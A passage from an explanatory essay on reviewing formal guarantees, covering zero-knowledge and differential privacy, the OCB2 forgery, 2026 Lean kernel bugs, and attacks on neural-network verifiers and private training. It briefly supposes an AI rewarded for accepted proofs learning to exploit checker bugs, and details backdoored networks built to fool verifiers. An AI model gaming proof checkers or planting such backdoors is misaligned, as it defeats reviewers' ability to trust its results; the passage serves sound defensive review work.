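2. Victor tosses a coin and asks for either r or r·x.
3. Peggy sends the answer z. Victor checks that z² = a in the first case, or z² = a·y in the second.

If Peggy could answer both questions, she could divide one answer by the other and get x. An impostor can therefore prepare for only one question per round, and has about one chance in a million of passing all twenty rounds.

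The proof is *zero-knowledge* if Victor could have produced a convincing record of the conversation by himself. He does this by choosing the question and the answer first. For example, if n = 77 and y = 23, Victor can choose the second question and the answer z = 5, then calculate that a must be 58. The check works because 58 · 23 = 1,334 and 5² = 25 leave the same remainder when divided by 77. Victor never used x, which is 10. The full definition requires that Victor can produce records with the same statistical pattern as real ones, or one that no efficient program can tell apart from it, even if he doesn't choose his questions by tossing a coin.

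If Peggy simply sends x, her proof convinces Victor but does not meet the definition, because he could not have written that message himself unless he knew how to factorise n. The definition also extends the older idea of an ordinary written proof, which is a conversation in which only one person sends a message.

"Differential privacy" had a similar start. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave an inequality that limits one person's influence on published results, and a method of adding noise that satisfies it. Publishing an exact total violates the inequality, because somebody who knows everyone else's data can subtract it from the total to find the remaining person's. Dwork also compared the definition with an older goal, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. She showed that no useful database can achieve this. If we know that a woman is two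 inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a database that gives that average reveals her height, even if she isn't in it.

Dwork and colleagues first published the definition of differential privacy in 2006 under the name "ε-indistinguishability". The current name replaced it the same year, and the theorems did not have to change.

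## Confirm that the proof has been checked

A theorem can be written in standard language and still be false, so either experts or a computer must check its proof step by step. Many security proofs exist only on paper, and a reviewer of those depends on the experts who have read them.

### How mathematicians come to trust a proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a written proof does little by itself to make a theorem credible. Mathematicians explain a new proof to colleagues, who look for gaps in it. If it survives, referees read it, and then a wider audience. Other people restate the theorem, generalise it, find new proofs and use it in their own work. This process tends to expose errors.

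This social process is slow and can fail. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group used long calculations to reach contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Only a third proof, by other researchers, gave grounds to favour the American result.

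De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because such proofs are very long but shallow, with thousands of routine steps and no idea that anyone would want to tell a colleague. In their view, nobody reads these proofs voluntarily or reuses them, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

They also imagined an automatic verifier that turns a 300-line program into a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the message would never appear for a real program, because every complex program has faults. They feared that if it did appear, programmers would remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, had already left out provisions for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have errors.

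The prediction was wrong, as seL4 and CompCert show, but the fear was more reasonable, given how buyers understood the claims about VIPER. Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later praised some of the paper's observations but objected that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

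### The proof behind OCB2

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge a message after seeing the encryption of just one other. They noted that people had "widely believed" OCB2 to be secure because of its proofs. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying".

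The attack is short enough to follow in full. OCB2 cuts a message into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, typically of 128 bits. It uses a block cipher E, which scrambles one block under a secret key. From the key and a number that is different for each message (the nonce), it also calculates secret masks Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on. For a message of m full blocks, with ⊕ again meaning addition without carrying, it works like this:

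- Every block except the last becomes Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Δᵢ) ⊕ Δᵢ.
- The last block becomes Cₘ = Mₘ ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ Δₘ), where ℓ is a fixed code for the block's length.
- The tag, which the recipient recalculates to detect tampering, is E(S ⊕ Δₘ ⊕ Δₘ₊₁), where S is the sum of all the message blocks.

Suppose the attacker sees the encryption of a two-block message whose first block happens to be ℓ and whose second block, M₂, the attacker knows. The attacker then sends the recipient a new message with the same nonce. It has one block, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. The recipient proceeds as follows:

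1. The only block is also the last, so the recipient calculates E(ℓ ⊕ Δ₁). This equals C₁ ⊕ Δ₁, because the sender used the same mask on the same input.
2. Adding this to C₁ ⊕ ℓ gives the decrypted message, ℓ ⊕ Δ₁.
3. The correct tag is therefore E(ℓ ⊕ Δ₁ ⊕ Δ₁ ⊕ Δ₂) = E(ℓ ⊕ Δ₂).
4. This is exactly M₂ ⊕ C₂, so the recipient accepts a message that nobody with the key ever sent.

An attacker who sees the decrypted message also learns the mask Δ₁. Within three weeks of the first paper, other cryptographers found a way to decrypt whole messages.

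Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, explains where the proof fails. One part shows that the masked cipher behaves like an ideal one, as long as its user never applies the same mask both with and without the final "⊕ Δ" and never runs the version without it backwards. Another part shows that OCB2 is secure if the masked cipher is ideal. The two results can be combined only if OCB2 always meets both conditions, and it doesn't. In the attack, the sender uses Δ₁ with the final addition and the recipient uses it without. Adding the mask at the end for the last block too repairs the scheme, and the repaired version has a new proof.

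The error probably lasted fourteen years for several reasons. OCB2 encrypts and decrypts correctly in normal use, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. The two main parts of the proof look convincing separately, and the mistake is in the step that joins them. Readers also trusted the design. When Inoue and Minematsu, who were studying the proof for educational purposes, noticed a small flaw, they first tried to repair it. OCB2 had been through the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, but apparently nobody had read the joining step closely enough.

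The committee responsible for the standard publicly announced a "major weakness" (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2019), and the next edition describes five methods instead of six (ISO/IEC, 2020). The attack doesn't work on OCB2's successor, OCB3, but Liénardy and Lafitte (2023) found that OCB3's proof also has an unstated condition. With short nonces, a correct implementation can lose both secrecy and protection against tampering until the user changes the key.

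### What a kernel adds

Lean's tools turn a proof into a fully detailed version for the kernel to check. These tools can have many bugs without causing Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel should reject a bad step wherever it came from.

A kernel would have rejected the OCB2 proof. In a formal version, the two rules would be conditions of the theorem about the masked cipher. Anyone applying that theorem to OCB2 would have to prove that OCB2 follows the rules, and no such proof exists. If the authors had left the rules out, the theorem about the masked cipher would have been false, and they could not have proved it.

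This largely answers the objection that nobody will ever read long program proofs, because nobody needs to read the steps. People still have to read the statement, find out what the proof takes for granted, and make sure that the check really took place. (In libcrux, the normal builds skipped it for some modules.) In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for this purpose on his blog, Xena:

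1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does it use?
4. Does an independent checker agree?

### Reading the statement and compiling the code

Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. His two-line Lean version looks right, but it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

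That mistake would be discovered as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement. A true statement that doesn't express what was intended is more dangerous. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, wrote a file that redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid because 1 × 0 = 0. The file passes the normal build and Lean's standard recheck, and Lean shows the theorem to users as 1 + 0 = 0.

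For some theorems, checking the statement alone takes a lot of reading. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Buzzard, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a definition that wrongly leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition that made the list too broad would only make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof wouldn't reveal that mistake.

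Lean checks a proof when someone compiles the code, so a file that nobody has compiled may not contain a valid proof. Buzzard compiles AI-generated code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run programs that might, for example, delete his files. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory compiling the 13 million lines. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

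Few reviewers have access to such a machine, but they can ask who outside the company has compiled the code and with which version of Lean. The version matters even for small files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how, after Buzzard's post, a website applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Two of the files no longer compiled with the newest release.

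### Axioms and second opinions

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem depends on, and most of mathematics needs only three:

| Name in Lean | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | When objects are grouped into classes, related objects belong to the same class |
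| `Classical.choice` | One can pick an element from anything that isn't empty |

An unfinished proof shows up in the list as `sorryAx`. Any other name outside the standard three needs an explanation, since people can add any axiom they like, including the theorem they want to prove. A change within the standard three is usually harmless. In eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems, `Classical.choice` appeared after an update to Lean although nobody had edited the files. The list also leaves out a theorem's own premises, which is how AIX's results on the Millennium problems could get a clean report.

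To check the proof a second time, the reviewer exports the detailed proof and runs it through a different kernel. The best-known alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, while the official kernel is written in another language. The same programming mistake is unlikely to occur in both.

How many of these checks a proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit a bug without anyone intending it. For proofs it counts as malicious, the guide recommends `comparator`. The reviewer supplies the statement in a separate file, along with the permitted axioms, and the tool checks that the submitted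 code proves exactly that statement. It would reject Rute's plus sign, because the reviewer's file would use the normal one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. Both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

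The proof has nothing to do with Collatz. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A proof could use this gap to derive a contradiction, and from that contradiction, any statement. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

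Nanoda did check that part of the definitions, but it had a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report to Lean, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's approach to these definitions. A second kernel therefore helps only if it is up to date and its developers wrote the relevant part independently.

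This was one of several faults that people found in Lean that summer, often with the help of AI:

| Fault | What it took to exploit | Which check exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel bug repaired on 22 July | Hostile code running alongside the kernel | `comparator` |
| Collatz bug | A specially built definition sent straight to the kernel | A current copy of nanoda |
| Further kernel bugs repaired by August | Hostile code; for some, an exported proof was enough | Nanoda |
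| String-handling bug | A proof that relies on compiled code | The list of axioms |

Patrick Hulin used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the July bug, according to release notes from Lean (2026). An AI system specialised in cybersecurity then helped find more mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of those. According to Lean's August release notes, some of the bugs could also get past `comparator` unless the user ran an external checker as well.

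The string-handling bug was outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits found it. For a piece of text at an absurdly distant position, Lean's mathematical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the entire text. This made it possible to "prove" in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor displayed its usual blue check marks. But the proof used `native_decide`, a command that relies on the result of compiled code, and this added a fourth entry to the list of axioms, which anyone who checked that list would have noticed.

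### Kernels with their own proofs

Since October 2026, Lean has included a command, `lake check`, that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it runs four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is true in a certain model built from sets. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can't accept one if the theorem holds for the running program. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

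The theorem has limits, which de Moura states openly:

- It assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel checked the proof. This is somewhat circular, but a false theorem about con-leche would have had to exploit a bug in the official kernel, and people can also check the proof with other kernels.
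- The theorem doesn't cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have a twin in Rust's.

Checking is fast enough for ordinary projects. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current way of using external kernels won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

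Lawrence Paulson, who developed Lean's rival Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel has too much in it. In Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4, developers build complicated definitions out of a few simple rules, so a mistake in that work can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has the complicated definitions built in, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson also compares storing detailed proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

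He is right that a smaller kernel is easier to trust, and he admits that Isabelle has had bugs too. His point about independent checkers was out of date within days. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the new kernel bugs found in the AI-assisted search. But these were deliberate tests, and neither de Moura nor he names a false proof that a second checker caught in ordinary use.

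### Which doubts are justified

The logic behind Lean is not in serious doubt. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) begins its discussion of Lean's reliability with this logic, which is a form of type theory. Thomas Hales led a project to check by machine his own 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Referees had spent years on the proof and said they were 99% certain that it was correct. The machine check took about 20 years of human work.

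Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate between type theory and ordinary set theory, given some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes the connection more precise. It proves that, for a large class of statements covering much of ordinary mathematics, Lean's logic and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in the set theory too.

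This is a strong argument about the logic, but it can't rule out mistakes in the program that applies it, and all the faults of 2026 were mistakes of that kind. They justify distrusting one kind of evidence, a single run of a single kernel on a proof that an AI system wrote and nobody reviewed. AI models helped find several of these bugs, so a reviewer has to assume that a model looking for a proof could come across another. A reviewer who receives an unreviewed AI-written proof should ask for the exact versions of Lean and the other checkers, and rerun the check with current ones.

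The events give much less reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in the usual way. According to de Moura, someone could reach the Collatz bug only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that people normally use would have rejected the definition. The bugs from the AI-assisted search also required special programming, which nobody is likely to do by accident.

A kernel bug doesn't make old machine-checked proofs worthless, because anyone can run them through the repaired kernel, which can recheck millions of lines in minutes. Cryptographers looking for gaps like OCB2's in other paper proofs have to reread them. The kernel repair came three days after Kumar's publication, compared with fourteen years for OCB2, though the kernel bug may have been there for much longer.

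For most reviewers, the statement deserves more time than the kernel. In Artificial Wasteland's review of its own pages, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. A seventh kernel would not have caught any of those errors, though this evidence comes from only one small site.

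## Guarantees for machine-learning systems that failed

Proofs about machine-learning systems fail for the same reasons as other proofs about software, but outsiders can often measure the failure. They can feed inputs to a neural network if they have a copy of it, or train it thousands of times if they have the training code. Researchers have refuted several published guarantees about image classifiers and private training methods in these ways.

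### What a robustness certificate proves

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label and answers with the highest. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make it answer differently. A *robustness certificate* rules this out for one image x₀ and one size of change r:

*For every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than r, the network gives x the same label as x₀.*

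Programs called verifiers try to prove such statements. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

The score is s = h₁ − h₂, and the answer is "cat" if s is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. For x = 2 the score is 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is "cat". If x may change by up to 0.5, the bounds are as follows:

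| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| h₁ | 2 | 4 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| s | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

The lowest possible score is above 0, so the answer is "cat" for every permitted x, and the certificate is proved.

If x may change by up to 1, the same method bounds the score between −1 and 5, which doesn't prove that the answer stays "cat". But for x between 1 and 3, the score is (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x, which is never below 1. The method's lower bound is too low because it subtracts the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 3, from the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = 1, and x can't be both. The method certifies changes smaller than 2/3, while the answer stays "cat" for all changes smaller than 1.5.

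Such a verifier is *incomplete*, because it can fail to certify a robust network. A *complete* verifier splits the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take far longer. Either kind should be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

### Attacks with rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the networks run on computers that round. This is the same kind of gap that broke Java's binary search. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned it into an attack on a complete verifier called MIPVerify:

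1. They took an image that MIPVerify reported as robust and dimmed it until it only just kept its certificate.
2. Among the permitted changes, they found the one that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to the pixels until rounding errors tipped the network over.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, using five methods of calculating the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted image that the network got wrong. The fastest method had the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82.

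All these images lie at the very edge of what the network can handle. Jia and Rinard warn that nobody has proved a small safety margin to be enough, such as verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and then promising only 0.09999. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that no small margin can be enough if the attacker designs the network.

Their attack uses a neuron that adds a huge number, its negative and 1. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have 53 binary digits, so 2^54 + 1 rounds to 2^54, and the order of the additions matters:

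- (2^54 − 2^54) + 1 = 1
- (2^54 + 1) − 2^54 = 0

The real network used the first order, but MIPVerify's solver lost the 1. The neuron therefore worked as a switch that the verifier could not detect. Zombori and colleagues built it into a classifier for handwritten digits. Whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier output the next digit, so it labelled a 3 as a 4.

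MIPVerify reported that changes of up to 0.1 could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, but the correct figure was now 100%.

Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence, randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion. Ordinary networks work as before, but the backdoor's two huge numbers no longer cancel. This permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the attempts. In the rest, the verifier revealed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images.

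Some verifiers based on bounds now guard against those attacks by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. But in 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that this rounding doesn't protect a deployed network, which may use fewer digits than the verifier assumed or add its numbers in a different order. They designed networks that behave normally in most environments but switch their answers in one. They say these networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of.

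Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts maker, illustrate the problem using sums near 2^53. If a computer adds 2^53 + 1 + 1 from left to right, it loses both 1s and gets 2^53. If it adds the 1s first, it gets 2^53 + 2. A verifier that adds the 1s first will calculate 2^53 + 2 as both the lower and upper bound, but a graphics card that adds from left to right will get 2^53, which is outside those bounds. The slides also report that a new verifier handles any order of addition and catches these backdoors. In February 2026 its developers were still preparing it for publication.

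A reviewer could have found this weakness in any of these certificates by checking whether the deployed machine uses the arithmetic the theorem assumes. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state these requirements openly. They also suggest using networks whose values are all multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes small errors.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

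Verifiers are programs, and they have ordinary bugs. Their developers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, whose organisers usually don't know the right answers. A tool that reports a network as not robust has to supply a counterexample, but a false report of "robust" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou appeared to have certified every case in one set, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

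In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers without relying on other verifiers. They trained small networks to make a mistake on one chosen input near a test example and to resist attacks everywhere else. They planted 206 such counterexamples in 26 networks, so any verifier that reported "robust" for one of them was wrong. Three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, made this error on some networks.

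α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a library. When a network averages neighbouring pixels, the library assumed that the averaging windows lie side by side without overlapping, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did overlap. Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak evidence, just as lean4lean's agreement with Lean's kernel was in the Collatz case. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors.

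Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*) built 225 cases in which the network is robust by construction. Several verifiers still reported counterexamples, mostly because of rounding when the permitted change was very close to the limit. In a separate test with networks known not to be robust, the researchers found a bug that made a popular verifier report "robust". Its developers have fixed the bug.

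*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results because the organisers noticed for the first time that the same counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another. The tools had a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers when a counterexample had to break the rule exactly, and 495 when it could miss by up to a millionth.

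Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter rule. To refute another tool's "robust", a counterexample must now meet every condition exactly when a fixed reference program runs the network. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. These are some of the results from the main track:

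| Tool | Place | Cases solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes both false certificates and violations reported without a valid counterexample. The latter probably make up most of Agate's total, since Agate is an early prototype and got credit for no counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they had AI write the code.

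The 2026 competition also included 60 cases from SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of them and had one answer marked wrong, while NeuralSAT had eight marked wrong. In 2024 the verifiers missed most of the planted counterexamples, so the tools have improved a lot.

Anyone who relies on a certificate can ask whether the exact version of the verifier used passed tests with known answers. A better solution would be for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require this eventually.

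### What a correct certificate leaves out

A network that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust. For this reason researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the label is right and the certificate holds. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
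| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 of full brightness | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 of full brightness | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The network that withstands larger changes is much less accurate even on unaltered images, so a buyer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the added robustness.

Each certificate also applies to only one image. A certified accuracy of 66% is some evidence of how well the network will do on similar photographs, but no theorem covers a new photograph.

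The kind of change matters too. A sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and fog alters nearly all of them. Some researchers certify more realistic changes, but only very small ones so far. One set of VNN-COMP cases covers movements of a robot's camera, and its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A company that advertises a "certified robust" vision system should therefore say what kind and size of change the claim covers, and for what share of images.

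### What epsilon promises

The definition of differential privacy is an inequality. Let M be a procedure that publishes statistics or trains a model, with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is 0, one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely.

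An old survey method shows how this works. Each person answers an embarrassing question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. This ratio is e^ε, so ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure of any individual's true answer, but the researcher can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes because the rate of lying is known.

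Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person's data is in the training set. Ignoring δ, no result can raise that probability above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is about 55% for ε = 0.21 and 94% for ε = 2.79.

### A promise of 0.21 and a measurement of 2.79

In 2022 Stevens and colleagues published a private training method called backpropagation clipping, together with its code. They reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^−5. This was about thirty times better than the best earlier result. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim with an audit:

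1. They took a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out.
2. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 normal digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus the odd one.
3. They measured how badly each model did on the odd digit. If the error was below a threshold, they guessed that the model had seen it.

They correctly guessed that 4,922 models had been trained on the digit, and wrongly guessed the same of 174 others. If the privacy claim were true, 174 wrong guesses would go with at most about 216 correct ones, apart from chance variation.

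To allow for chance, they calculated that the true rate of correct guesses was almost certainly above 4,491 in 100,000, and the rate of false alarms below 274. The definition then gives

e^ε ≥ (0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ≈ 16.4,

so ε is at least 2.79. The probability that bad luck produced such a result is below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues chose the digit and the threshold with other models, which they then threw away, because otherwise a lucky choice could have exaggerated the leak.

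An audit can only give a lower bound. The definition covers every possible attack, so an audit can refute the claim with one successful attack but can't confirm it with a failed one. The true value for this code could be well above 2.79, since a more skilled attacker might guess more accurately.

The mistake made the noise 4,096 times too small. Private training limits how much each example can influence a step, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code processed 4,096 images at a time and averaged their errors, which divided each image's influence by 4,096. It applied the limit after this division but calculated the noise as if it had applied the limit before.

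A simple check would have exposed this. If one example can contribute at most s, then 4,096 examples can contribute at most 4,096 · s, but the steps in the real program were larger. The audit would also have been practical. Tramèr and colleagues used 200,000 models partly to get a clearer picture, but 1,000 would have been enough to reject 0.21 with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

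Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which makes the models considerably less accurate. They were experienced researchers, and two of them, Joseph Near and David Darais, later wrote NIST's guidelines for judging differential-privacy claims. Tramèr and colleagues call such errors "surprisingly common" and name two earlier projects with very similar ones.

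Since then, researchers have tried to make audits easier to use and less demanding to compute. Some audits need only one training run because they include many marked examples at once and count how many a guesser can identify from the finished model. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines a limitation of this method, which is that its lower bound can stay below the true epsilon. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) addresses software that chains many private steps together, which is hard to audit from inputs and outputs alone. It proposes a "privacy debugger" that also uses some knowledge of the program's inner workings and that developers would run routinely, as they do other tests.

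### Private on paper, but not private

Some published versions of the sparse vector technique were wrong as methods, unlike backpropagation clipping, where the code didn't match the method. The technique answers a long series of questions such as "Is this count above the threshold?" and uses up privacy only for the few answers that are "yes". A correct version adds noise to the threshold and to every count. In 2017 Min Lyu, Dong Su and Ninghui Li showed that four published variants did not give the privacy claimed for them.

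One of these variants added noise to the threshold but not to the counts. Two questions are enough to break it. Suppose that changing one person's data turns D into D′:

| | First count | Second count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| D′ | 1 | 0 |

With D, the answers are "no, yes" whenever the noisy threshold is above 0 and at most 1, which happens with positive probability. With D′, the same answers would need a threshold both above 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. Anyone who sees "no, yes" can therefore be certain that the data isn't D′. The ratio in the definition is infinite, so no value of epsilon can bound it.

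An auditor using these two datasets would find the leak quickly, but would have to think of them first. Attempting a machine-checked proof would have exposed the error without them, as it would have for OCB2.

### InstaHide

Huang, Song, Li and Arora published InstaHide in 2020 as a way to share training images without revealing them. It took second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. InstaHide encodes a private image by blending it with several other images, some from a public collection, and then flipping the sign of each pixel at random. Networks can learn from the encoded images with only a small loss of accuracy.

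The designers argued that an attacker would have to solve a hard computational problem. They didn't define privacy with anything comparable to epsilon, so they never stated exactly what an attacker would be unable to learn. If an attacker recovered the blurred outline of a face, nobody could say whether the guarantee had failed.

The random signs protect very little. If a pixel in the blend has the value 0.48, the encoded pixel is 0.48 or −0.48, and anyone can drop the sign to get the blend back. The designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encoded images made from only 100 private ones, so each private image was in many blends. The attackers dropped the signs, worked out which blends shared a private image and reconstructed recognisable versions of the originals. They treated the public images as noise, so they did not have to solve the problem that the designers' security argument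 relied on.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, also supplied the missing definitions of privacy, based on two kinds of attack that such a scheme might have to withstand. They proved that no scheme can meet the stronger definition, and their practical attack showed that InstaHide did not meet the weaker one either.

InstaHide's designers later wrote that the scheme is most vulnerable when the encoded images are released, and that the attack needs much more computing power for larger collections. Both points may be right, but a privacy definition would have stated from the start what the attacker sees and how much computing power the scheme can withstand. Users could then have decided whether that was enough for their photographs.

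Asking for that definition would have exposed the problem before anyone attacked the scheme. The false claim of ε = 0.21 was better in this respect, because it made a prediction about how well an attacker could guess that outsiders could test. They learned that the claim was wrong and by how much, and they found the line of reasoning that needed repair. A robustness certificate is similarly open to refutation, since a single permitted image with a different label would disprove it. As with the no-crash theorem about the 239 test programs, this counts in a guarantee's favour, and it counts for more if capable people have tried to refute the guarantee and failed. InstaHide's designers also deserve some credit, because they published a challenge that gave attackers a definite target.

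## Reviewing proposals to prove AI systems safe

A robustness certificate covers small changes to a single image. Some AI researchers hope to prove that an advanced AI system will not seriously harm people, which is far more ambitious. Two position papers set out most of the ideas. They make different claims, though people often discuss them as one proposal.

### Software that carries its own proof

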